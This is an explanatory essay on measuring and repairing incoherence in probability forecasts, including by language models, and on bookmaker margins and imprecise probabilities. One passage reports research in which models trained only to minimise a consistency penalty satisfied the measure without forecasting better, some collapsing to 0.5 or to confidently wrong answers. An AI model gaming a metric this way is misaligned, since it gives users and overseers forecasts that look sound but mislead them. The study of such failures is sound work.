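The arbitrage profit has a different weakness. If a system gives Report B for each of ten machines, the profit for all thirty answers is 0.05, the same as for one machine, because spreading the stakes over more machines doesn't raise the gain per unit staked. Correcting nine of the ten reports would still leave the profit at 0.05, even though the total change needed would fall from 1.5 to 0.15 and the squared distance from 0.075 to 0.0075. The arbitrage profit therefore works for finding the worst contradiction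 in a set, but it tracks gradual improvement poorly.

The philosopher Julia Staffel proposed choosing a measure of incoherence so that reducing it brings more of something valuable. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) accepts this strategy but argues that exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well probabilities guide action. It uses proper scoring rules for both accuracy and practical value. If the two rules are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. For a tester who cares about the Brier score, the squared distance from coherence is the natural choice because moving to the nearest coherent estimates is guaranteed to lower that score by at least that amount.

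### Do more coherent forecasters predict better?

The theorem compares a forecast with its own repaired version, so it doesn't imply that the more coherent of two forecasters is the more accurate, as Reports A and B show. Paleka and colleagues tested whether more coherent language models tend to be more accurate forecasters.

They used ten checks. Seven are standard rules: complement, implication, conjunction bounds, disjunction bounds, the sum rule, the product rule and total probability. The other three require that:

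- paraphrases of a question get the same probability
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)
- the product rule holds for three events, so that P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C)

Their first measure treats the forecasts as prices in a market that adjusts after each trade. If a trader moves the price of an event from p to p′ and the event happens, the trader earns ln p′ − ln p. If it doesn't happen, the trader earns ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p). The measure is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices to a coherent set. This profit is finite even with no limit on stakes, and it equals the guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score.

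For an event with probability p whose opposite has probability q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1 and give 0.010, roughly the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss by the same amount but give 0.057. Under a logarithmic score, a gap of 0.1 is more serious near 0 and 1 because it can mean a tenfold difference in probability.

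The second measure, called frequentist, allows for the noise of a forecaster that simulates each event. For a complementary pair it is

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001),

and a pair fails above 0.129. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are certain.

Paleka and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 as forecasters, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the forecasters' training data ended. Another model combined the questions into logically related sets. Each forecaster was given 5,000 sets (500 for the costly o1-preview) and answered the questions in each set one at a time.

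The table gives the correlation across forecasters between violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites, market measure | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News, market measure | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Product rule, three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
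| Conjunction bounds | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| A, or B and not A | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Complement | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Sum rule | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Disjunction bounds | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

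At most 14 forecasters remained after excluding those with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. With so few, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily be due to chance. Better models may also be both more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the market measure's 0.62 and 0.49.

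The product rules stand out in both question sets, possibly because they are hard to satisfy with uninformative answers. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the two product rules, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and it also fails the rule that splits "A or B" into two parts. On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations under the market measure.

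o1-mini failed the complement check on more than half of the pairs, but it and the other models tested are now obsolete, so their violation rates are mainly of historical interest. The link between incoherence and accuracy is less dated. Andrews and Sarkar found a close rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score in newer models, and Potash found that, within each model, answers with larger residuals were less accurate.

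### Repairing one check at a time

If less coherent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster more coherent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this idea with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, it generates related questions, asks a base model about all of them, and replaces the answers with the coherent prices a trader would choose. It then reports only the adjusted answer to the original question.

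For a paraphrase, this amounts to averaging the two answers in log-odds. For a complementary pair, it averages the direct answer with 1 minus the answer to the negated question. The system can also repeat the repair, using each round's repaired answers as input to the next. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions after four rounds. For total probability, each round used a new related question instead.

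| Repaired check | Violation of that check | Violation of the product rule | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Complement | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair improved the check it targeted, but repairing complements doubled the violation of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing paraphrases or total probability slightly lowered (improved) Brier scores, but Paleka and colleagues do not regard the improvements in accuracy or in other checks as reliable.

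A repair can make other checks fail because it treats each question separately. Suppose a system gives probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B given A, and 0.3 for "A and B", which satisfy the product rule. When asked the negated questions, the system gives answers consistent with the first two probabilities, but it gives 0.5 instead of 0.7 for "not both". The complement repair leaves the first two probabilities alone and raises "A and B" to about 0.40. The probabilities now pass the complement check but fail the product rule, which still requires 0.30 for "A and B".

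Removing incoherence doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer either. The theorem guarantees a better combined score across all the questions in the set, whatever the outcomes, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of the answers. If the generated question gets a worse answer than the original, the repair moves the original answer towards the error. The higher Brier score after the complement repair suggests that GPT-4o mini gave worse answers to negated questions.

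Repairing all ten checks together would take 49 model calls per question in each round. Four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with this cheap model, so Paleka and colleagues tested only a few combinations.

### A test of repair on newer forecasts

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to remove incoherence from forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the complement and a chain of events in which each implies the next, and sometimes added other outcomes to complete a partition. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast each event separately.

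The forecasts were far from coherent. The probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but their sum was off by about 0.22 (root mean square). For partitions, which are sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen, the sum was off by about 0.47. Bad questions probably don't explain this, because a manual check of 150 question sets that had passed an automatic filter found no errors in their logical relations.

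| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in complement and partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads all forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Separate recalibration of each answer | +1.7% | +28% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection removed all the measured incoherence but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8% (0.004 from 0.152). The theorem guarantees a larger reduction for the whole set of related questions. From the complement pairs alone, the reduction per set must average at least half the squared residual, or 0.023. The reported Brier score covers only the original questions, so most of the guaranteed reduction must have been on the generated questions.

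Averaging ten runs of the same question reduced error more than projection did, even though more than half of the complement and partition violations remained. Noise therefore accounted for more of the removable error than logical contradiction did. The untrained language model made the forecasts perfectly coherent but less accurate, so coherence alone does not show that a repair worked.

In the most successful method, Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the questions, forecasts and reasoning for a whole set and produce new forecasts. They rewarded it about equally for accuracy, coherence and closeness to the original forecasts. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for projection. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning helps the model decide which.

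### Side effects of repair

**Projection can spread an error.** Suppose a system correctly answers 0.5 for the bearing and 0.3 for the filter but gives 0.35 for the wire instead of 0.2. The total is 1.15, so projection subtracts 0.05 from each answer and gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The error for the wire falls from 0.15 to 0.10, but the other two answers are now 0.05 too low. The total squared error falls from 0.0225 to 0.015, as the theorem guarantees. But a mechanic who cleans the filter whenever its probability is above 0.28 would be worse off, because after projection the mechanic would wrongly skip the cleaning.

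Past outcomes can reduce this problem. If they show that the squared errors of the wire answers are usually eight times as large as those of the other two, the workshop can use a weighted projection that moves the wire answer eight times as far as each of the others. The result is 0.485, 0.285 and 0.23. The total alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

**Recalibration can create incoherence.** Platt scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, adjusts each new forecast using the calibration slope and intercept of past forecasts. If a system's log-odds are twice as spread out as they should be, the correction halves them. In Report A, this changes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.25. The new answers are closer to the true chances, with a total squared error of 0.015 instead of 0.06, but they add up to 1.19. The row for separate recalibration in the previous table shows the same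 effect, although there the Brier score also got worse.

Recalibrating first and projecting second avoids this. Projecting the recalibrated answers gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, with a squared error of about 0.003. If the workshop projected first, projection would leave Report A unchanged and recalibration would then make it incoherent. Projecting second still changes every recalibrated answer, so the workshop should check calibration on the final forecasts.

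### Training models to be coherent

Training a model to predict text doesn't by itself make its answers coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives an example. Suppose two writers have produced equal amounts of text, one always asserting a claim and the other always denying it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. Both answers correctly predict what the writer would say, but a user who can choose the wording can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 and sell it at 0.8. More data or a larger model would not close the gap, because the predictions are already perfect.

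One remedy is to penalise incoherence during training. Andrews proposed using the size of the best Dutch book as the penalty, since it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, applies a similar idea in "Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation", which further trains a model by penalising the profit a bettor could guarantee on four types of related questions. The resulting model was more coherent than one trained to minimise the Brier score on labelled answers, including on questions unlike those in its training. This comparison is of coherence, so it doesn't show that the model's probabilities became more accurate.

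Training a model with a penalty only on incoherence can also make its forecasts worse. Projection moves a forecast to the nearest coherent point, but training can reduce the penalty by moving it to any coherent point. For example, a model could move from the forecast in Report B to probabilities of 0, 0 and 1, making it certain that the wire is loose. The bettor's profit would fall from 0.05 to zero, but the expected excess Brier score would rise from 0.0075 to 0.98.

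Paleka and colleagues warned that a model trained for consistency might learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting better. Dragonevskiy later observed this kind of failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The control runs trained it only to answer factual yes-or-no questions, while the other runs added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistent probabilities for complementary claims and for the same claim in two question formats. The median profit on complementary claims fell from 0.331 in the control runs to 0.003 with the penalty. But average accuracy on chained comparisons, such as inferring that A is older than C from two given facts, fell from 95% to 70%. One of the four runs lost no accuracy, while two performed no better than chance. Some models had moved every answer towards 0.5, and others had become confident in answers that were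 consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth.

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known, to anchor the answers to the facts.

| | Control | Bettor and anchor | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on complementary claims | 0.282 | 0.0015 | 0.118 |
| Average profit between question formats | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.137 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% | – |

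Eight of the ten runs with both penalties passed the stability test. The second experiment also gave the bettor's profit less weight and kept the best version of the model from each run. Four runs at the original weight stayed accurate too, so the lower weight isn't what prevented the collapse, but choosing the best version may have helped. The anchor alone made complementary claims more coherent, because it trained the model on both a claim and its negation. It didn't reduce differences between question formats, so the reduction in those differences came from the bettor.

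The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family. One of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the same settings collapsed to near-chance accuracy on facts. Four further runs with a weaker bettor or a stronger anchor did not collapse, which suggests that developers need to adjust the balance between the two for each model.

Projection without training gave mixed results on the original 1.5-billion-parameter model. It raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on complementary claims but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on claims presented in two formats. The model was guessing on the second group, and forcing two guesses to agree added no information about which was right.

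## When do probabilities that add up to more than 1 contain a margin?

A bookmaker's odds almost always imply probabilities that add up to more than 1. These numbers are prices at which the bookmaker sells bets, so they don't contradict one another, and the excess is the margin that earns it a profit. Whether a total of 1.15 is a fault or a margin therefore depends on whether the numbers are estimates or prices.

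### From odds to prices

British bookmakers usually quote fractional odds. At odds of 3/1, a customer who bets £1 gets back £4 if the bet wins (the £1 stake plus £3) and nothing if it loses. The customer therefore pays £0.25 for each £1 of potential payout, which implies a probability of 0.25. In general, odds of a/b imply a probability of b/(a + b).

*Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability* (Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes, 2019) gives the example of a football match with odds of 3/4 for a win, 13/5 for a draw and 16/5 for a loss. The implied probabilities are 0.571, 0.278 and 0.238, which total 1.087, so the overround is 0.087.

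The bookmaker keeps a slightly smaller share of the stakes than this. If customers bet in proportion to the prices, it takes in 1.087 for every 1 it pays out and keeps 0.087/1.087, or 8.0%. Whelan points out in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker’s Profit Margin* that many online calculators mix up the two numbers. When the prices add up to 1.5, the bookmaker keeps 33% of the stakes, not 50%.

Suppose a dealer sells bets on the three machine faults at the prices in Report B: 0.55 for the bearing, 0.35 for the filter and 0.25 for the wire. A customer who buys all three pays 1.15 and receives 1, whichever fault is present. No other combination of purchases guarantees the customer a profit. The dealer can still lose money on a particular machine, for example if every customer bets on the bearing and it is worn.

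The dealer loses this protection if it must also buy at the same prices, as coherence tests assume, because a customer can then sell all three bets to the dealer for a guaranteed profit.

For a margin to protect the seller, the price list must also cover everything on offer. Nakharutai and colleagues add a free coupon to the football example. A new customer bets £5 on the draw, receives a free £5 bet and uses it on the loss. If the customer also stakes about £10.29 on the win and another 48p on the loss, they gain about £2.24 whatever happens, despite the overround.

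### Upper and lower probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory that allows two prices for each bet. *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, by Miranda, introduces it. The lower probability of an event is the highest price someone will pay for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell that bet. At prices between the two, they don't commit to buying or selling. If the two prices are equal, that price is an ordinary probability.

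Selling a bet on an event is the same as buying a bet on its opposite. A dealer who sells the bearing bet at 0.55 gains 0.55 if the bearing is sound and loses 0.45 if it is worn. Buying a bet on "the bearing is sound" for 0.45 gives the same gain and loss. The upper probability of an event therefore equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite.

Selling prices for a whole partition also imply buying prices. If the dealer sells the filter and wire bets for a total of 0.60, it gains 0.60 if the bearing is worn and loses 0.40 otherwise. This is the same as buying the bearing bet for 0.40. Repeating the calculation for the other faults gives each fault a range from its buying price to its selling price.

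| Fault | Implied lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Blocked filter | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Loose wire | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.70 | 1.15 |

The bounds can also describe a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each member has a coherent opinion. The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest.

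Upper probabilities can therefore total more than 1 without any profit motive. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, considers someone who judges only that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The distributions that satisfy these judgments give a win, a draw and a loss lower probabilities of 1/3, 1/4 and 0, and upper probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. The upper probabilities total 1.33, more than 1, because information is missing.

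Bounds can lose some of that information. The probabilities 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3 for win, draw and loss fit within all of Walley's bounds, but they make a loss more likely than a draw, which contradicts the original judgments.

### Two standards for a set of bounds

A set of buying and selling prices meets the weaker standard, avoiding sure loss, if no combination of trades at those prices is certain to lose money. This holds exactly when at least one probability distribution fits within all the bounds.

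Coherence of the bounds, the stricter standard, requires each bound to be as tight as the others imply, so that some distribution within the bounds reaches it. *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures* (2014) gives an example with upper probabilities of 0.5 for one outcome, 0.3 for another and 1 for "either of the two". These bounds avoid sure loss, since the distribution 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 satisfies them. But they are incoherent because the first two bounds already limit the probability of "either of the two" to 0.8.

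This requirement is looser than coherence for single probabilities, which one distribution must reproduce exactly. Report B is incoherent if its numbers are read as single probabilities, but coherent if they are read as upper probabilities.

Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, list three conditions for coherent bounds on a partition:

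- The lower bounds add up to at most 1, and the upper bounds to at least 1.
- Each lower bound is at least 1 minus the sum of the other upper bounds.
- Each upper bound is at most 1 minus the sum of the other lower bounds.

If no lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the first condition is enough to avoid sure loss. The other two keep the bounds tight. *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) gives a short proof of the third. If a distribution reaches the upper bound for one outcome, it must give every other outcome at least its lower bound. Its probabilities total 1, so that upper bound plus the other outcomes' lower bounds can't exceed 1.

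Suppose the dealer keeps Report B's selling prices but offers to buy the three bets for 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. No customer can guarantee a profit. But if the dealer buys the bearing and filter bets for a total of 0.80, that is the same as selling the wire bet for 0.20, so its asking price of 0.25 for the wire bet is too high to be coherent with its other prices. This mistake can only lose the dealer business, because customers can make the wire bet for 0.20 by selling the dealer the other two bets.

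A total below 1 is a more serious mistake. If the selling prices are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, a customer can buy all three bets for 0.90 and receive 1. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, measure the guaranteed profit as a share of the most the customer could lose on the separate bets, which here is 0.10/0.90, or 11%. The numbers are also incoherent as single probabilities, so they are wrong as either fair prices or selling prices and would be acceptable only as buying prices.

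For buying prices the reverse holds, and a total above 1 guarantees the dealer a loss. If the dealer bought all three bets at Report B's prices, the customer would gain 0.15 whatever happened. The customer's risks on the separate bets would total 0.45 + 0.65 + 0.75 = 1.85, so the guaranteed return would be 8%.

### Six ways to remove a margin

Bookmakers rarely publish the estimates behind their odds, so forecasters have to infer them. In the table, π is the price of one bet, S is the total of the prices and n is the number of outcomes. If a method has an unknown constant, forecasters choose its value so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

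| Method | Formula | Bearing | Filter | Wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the total | π/S | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.217 |
| Equal subtraction | π − (S − 1)/n | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Log-odds shift | log-odds of π, minus c | 0.492 | 0.299 | 0.209 |
| Power | πᵏ | 0.501 | 0.297 | 0.202 |
| Shin | [√(z² + 4(1 − z)π²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)] | 0.494 | 0.301 | 0.205 |
| Equal confidence | π − c√(1 − π) | 0.507 | 0.298 | 0.195 |

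Dividing each price by the total assumes that the seller raised every price by the same percentage, so the expected loss is the same share of the stake on every bet. Subtracting an equal amount from each price assumes that the seller added the same amount to each. This can produce negative probabilities when one outcome is very unlikely. For example, prices of 0.90, 0.22 and 0.03 total 1.15, and subtracting 0.05 from each leaves −0.02 for the last.

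The power method raises every price to the same power, which is about 1.16 for Report B. This reduces low prices by a larger percentage than high ones and never makes a probability negative.

In Hyun Song Shin's model from the early 1990s, bookmakers add a margin because a share z of the betting comes from insiders who know the result. The bookmaker always loses to the insiders, so it raises its prices to recover the money from everyone else. An insider's bet on an unlikely outcome costs the bookmaker more because it pays out more for each pound staked, so the prices of unlikely outcomes rise by a larger percentage. For Report B, the formula implies that z is about 7.6%. With only two outcomes, Shin's formula reduces to equal subtraction.

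Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) propose the equal-confidence method in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*. They assume that the bookmaker wants to be equally confident of making a profit on each outcome, and that the number of bets on an outcome is proportional to its price. The method lowers each price by the same number of standard errors. For Report B, it subtracts 0.043 from the bearing's probability and 0.055 from the wire's.

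Equal subtraction recovers the true chances only because the example was built that way. With real odds, choosing between methods requires evidence from outcomes.

### The favourite-longshot bias

In many betting markets, customers lose a larger share of their stakes on unlikely outcomes (longshots) than on likely ones (favourites), a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Report B's prices have the same pattern. A customer who pays 0.55 for the bearing bet gets back 0.50 on average, a loss of 9%, while a customer who pays 0.25 for the wire bet gets back 0.20 on average, a loss of 20%. Dividing each price by the total therefore gives a probability that is too low for the favourite (0.478) and too high for the longshot (0.217).

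Erik Štrumbelj compared methods in 2014 and favoured Shin's. Strumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that division produces biased probabilities. Goto and colleagues tested division, two versions of Shin's method, the power method and their own method on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, using odds from five bookmakers. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty, where lower is better.

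| Bookmaker | Division | Shin, original version | Power | Equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

Division was the worst method for all five bookmakers. The equal-confidence method was significantly better than every alternative for three of them, but the power method beat it for Bet365 and William Hill. All the differences are small. Giving each of the three results a probability of 1/3 would produce a penalty of 1.0986. The odds improve on that by about 0.095, and the choice of method changes this improvement by about 1% at most.

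Goto and colleagues also estimated the favourite-longshot bias directly, by raising each price to a power β and then dividing by the total of the results. A β of 1 means no bias, and larger values mean more. The best values ranged from 1.06 for Pinnacle to 1.15 for Interwetten. If the same relationship held for Report B's prices, they would imply a probability of 0.487 for the bearing with Pinnacle's β and 0.500 with Interwetten's.

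The bias differed between types of outcome. The methods that correct for longshots tended to predict too few draws, while division predicted about the right number. Goto and colleagues suggest that draws have a weaker favourite-longshot bias than wins and losses. Applying the same correction to every outcome therefore makes some probabilities worse, even when it improves them on average.

They also questioned Shin's explanation of the margin. They argue that if insiders cause it, markets with smaller margins should have fewer insiders and less accurate odds, but they found no significant correlation between margin and accuracy. That result is weak evidence against the explanation, because many other things affect how accurate a bookmaker's odds are. Even if the explanation behind a formula is wrong, the formula can still predict well.

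You can't tell from one set of prices how much of each price is margin and how much is error. Suppose one dealer correctly estimates the probabilities as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and adds 0.05 to each. A second dealer estimates them as 0.478, 0.304 and 0.217 and raises each by 15%. Both end up with the prices in Report B, but only the second dealer's estimates are biased.

Outcomes would show which estimates are right, though a tester would need more than 4,000 machines to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true frequency of 0.5 from one of 0.478. Even then, the tester would know only how the prices relate to the true chances. If the bearing was worn in half of the machines, the first dealer's estimate would be correct and the second dealer's wrong, but the tester still couldn't tell from the prices which dealer had set them.

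### Market prices and AI forecasts

Margins can enter an AI system's forecasts through its inputs. A system that copies the figures in Report B as probabilities will overstate the probability of every fault by 0.05. If someone asks only about the bearing, no coherence test can reveal the excess, because the answer of 0.55 is coherent on its own. Once outcomes were known, the excess would look like an ordinary bias.

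The error grows if the system multiplies copied prices. The probability that two independent machines both have worn bearings is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the copied prices give 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The overstatement grows from 10% for one machine to 21% for two and 61% for five. Bookmakers benefit from the same effect. *Expected Values and Variances in Bookmaker Payouts*, by Cortis, shows that they can increase their profitability by offering more bets that combine several events.

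Developers of statistical forecasting systems already remove the margin from odds before using them. Goto and colleagues report that their open-source version of the equal-confidence method was credited in more than 100 medal-winning solutions in forecasting competitions. This shows that the method is popular, but it isn't a controlled comparison with the alternatives.

The choice of method for removing the margin also matters when testers use a market as a benchmark. Suppose an AI system had a logarithmic penalty of 1.0050 on the matches covered by Interwetten's odds. If the tester divided the prices by their total, the bookmaker's penalty would be 1.00575, and the system would appear to beat the bookmaker. With the power method, the bookmaker's penalty would be 1.00455, and the system would appear to do worse.

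The evidence about language models is less direct. ForecastBench includes the current price in its market questions, but its scores don't show how a model would handle a margin. The market's selling price alone contains a one-sided margin, but a price halfway between the buying and selling prices doesn't. A direct test would give a model odds for the same match with an overround of 0.05 in one session and 0.15 in another, and ask for the probability of every result. The model's totals would rise from 1.05 to 1.15 if it copied the probabilities implied by the odds, and would both be 1 if it removed the margin.

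Some learning systems set prices themselves. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) analyses an algorithm that learns what to charge for bets on an event and its opposite. The paper also considers a bookmaker who knows only that the event's probability lies within a range. If the bookmaker prices each bet at or above the highest probability that the range allows for that outcome, the bookmaker's expected profit is never negative, whatever customers buy. For example, a bookmaker who believes that the chance of a worn bearing is between 0.45 and 0.55 should charge at least 0.55 for "worn" and at least 0.55 for "sound". These prices add up to at least 1.10 even though the bookmaker's beliefs don't conflict. A tester who read them as the system's probabilities would wrongly conclude that the system was incoherent.

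### How to test for a margin

The best evidence of a margin is a statement by the designer that the numbers are selling prices or upper limits. We should expect such numbers to add up to more than 1. The designer must say this before the test, since otherwise anyone could excuse an excess by calling it a margin afterwards.

A seller who wants a profit charges extra for bets on both an event and its opposite, so the two prices add up to more than 1. Shrinking estimates towards 0.5 leaves the total for an event and its opposite at 1, even when it raises the total for the three faults.

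An excess of stable size suggests a margin. If a seller follows a fixed rule, such as adding 15% or 0.05 to every price, a tester can predict the totals for partitions of different sizes. Noise around coherent estimates would instead produce some totals above 1 and others below. But a seller may vary its margin between markets, so an unstable excess doesn't rule out a margin.

An unintended bias can pass both of these tests. A system whose readout accidentally adds 0.05 to every answer gives the same numbers as a dealer who adds 0.05 for profit.

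To find out whether a system treats its numbers only as selling prices or would also buy at them, a tester can ask for the highest price it would pay for each bet. If the system sells the bearing bet for 0.55 and the opposite bet for 0.55, it should be willing to buy the bearing bet for 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The same rule gives lower bounds of 0.25 for the filter and 0.15 for the wire, so the three lower bounds total 0.85. If the system instead offers to buy the three bets at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25, the margin explanation fails, because a customer can make a certain profit by selling all three to the system.

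The lower bounds can follow a proportional rule too. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) describes the pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse betting. For an event with probability P and a margin of δ, the upper probability is (1 + δ)P, capped at 1, and the lower probability is (1 + δ)P − δ, with a floor of 0. With δ = 0.15 and the probabilities from division, the model gives a range of 0.40 to 0.55 for the bearing, the same range that Report B's prices imply on their own.

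A language model might misunderstand a question about buying and selling, or calculate one price from the other without using either in its decisions. The tester should therefore ask for the two prices in separate sessions and, where possible, check that the system trades at them.

A margin doesn't explain the answers that Li and colleagues collected from Jev. Its average totals were above 1 both for the three labels and for a label and its opposite, as they would be with a margin. But if these were selling prices, its answers to "Is the label either Y or Z?" should contain a margin too. Each item has three such questions, and the answer to exactly two of them is yes, so a customer who bought all three bets would receive 2. Jev's answers to these questions averaged 0.624, so the three bets would cost only 1.87 on average, and the customer would make a certain profit of about 0.13 per item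 over the whole set. Jev's answers therefore can't all be upper probabilities that avoid sure loss.

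## How can deliberate caution be told from unintended bias?

A designer may raise a probability out of caution, because overlooking a fault can do more harm than checking for one that isn't there. Suppose a diagnostic system gives a probability of 0.30 that a machine has a loose wire, although only 20% of these machines have one. The designer may have added the extra 0.10 on purpose because a loose wire can start a fire, or the system may just be wrong.

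The system's answer about the opposite event is a first clue. Suppose it gives 0.30 to "the wire is faulty" when the correct probability is 0.20. If it gives 0.70 to "the wire is sound", the two answers are coherent and both are biased by 0.10. If it gives 0.80, it has raised only the probability of the fault, and the two answers add up to 1.10.

### Why outcomes can't separate caution from error

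Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 machines a 0.30 probability of having loose wires, and mechanics find loose wires in 200 of them. On a reliability diagram, this group lies 0.10 below the diagonal whether the overestimate comes from deliberate caution or unintended bias. Inspecting more machines would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

Comparing the gaps at several probabilities doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a designer trains a system to minimise squared error, but counts errors w times as heavily when the fault is present. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is

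wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q).

The system therefore does best by reporting w times the true odds. If w is about 1.71, it reports true chances of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 as 0.30, 0.42 and 0.63. Suppose a second system has no such weighting but overestimates the odds of every fault by 71% because its training data contained too many faulty machines. The two systems give the same answers about every machine, so their reliability diagrams are identical. Both give 0.70 to "the wire is sound" and pass the complement check. Their answers for the three faults add up to about 1.35, so a partition check would detect the distortion in both systems but would not identify its cause.

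### Inferring a forecaster's costs from its errors

Economists have the same problem with forecasts of growth or inflation, which often err more in one direction than the other. Many studies concluded from this that the forecasters were irrational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that if overestimates are even slightly worse than underestimates, or the reverse, the usual tests of rationality have little ability to distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who is avoiding the worse error.

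In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) start with a family of loss functions, which assign a penalty to each possible error. They then ask which function would make the observed forecasts rational.

In the simplest family, the loss is α for each unit of underestimation and 1 − α for each unit of overestimation. Suppose a workshop forecasts how many machines will arrive each week, and planning for one too few costs three times as much as planning for one too many, so α is 0.75. The workshop should raise its forecast until arrivals stay below it in 75% of weeks. At that point, planning for one more machine would save three units of cost in 25% of weeks and add one unit in the other 75%, so the average cost would not change.

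A tester can run this calculation backwards. If arrivals were below the forecast in 75 of 100 weeks, the estimate of α is 0.75 and the implied cost ratio is 3 to 1. With only 100 weeks, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 5.

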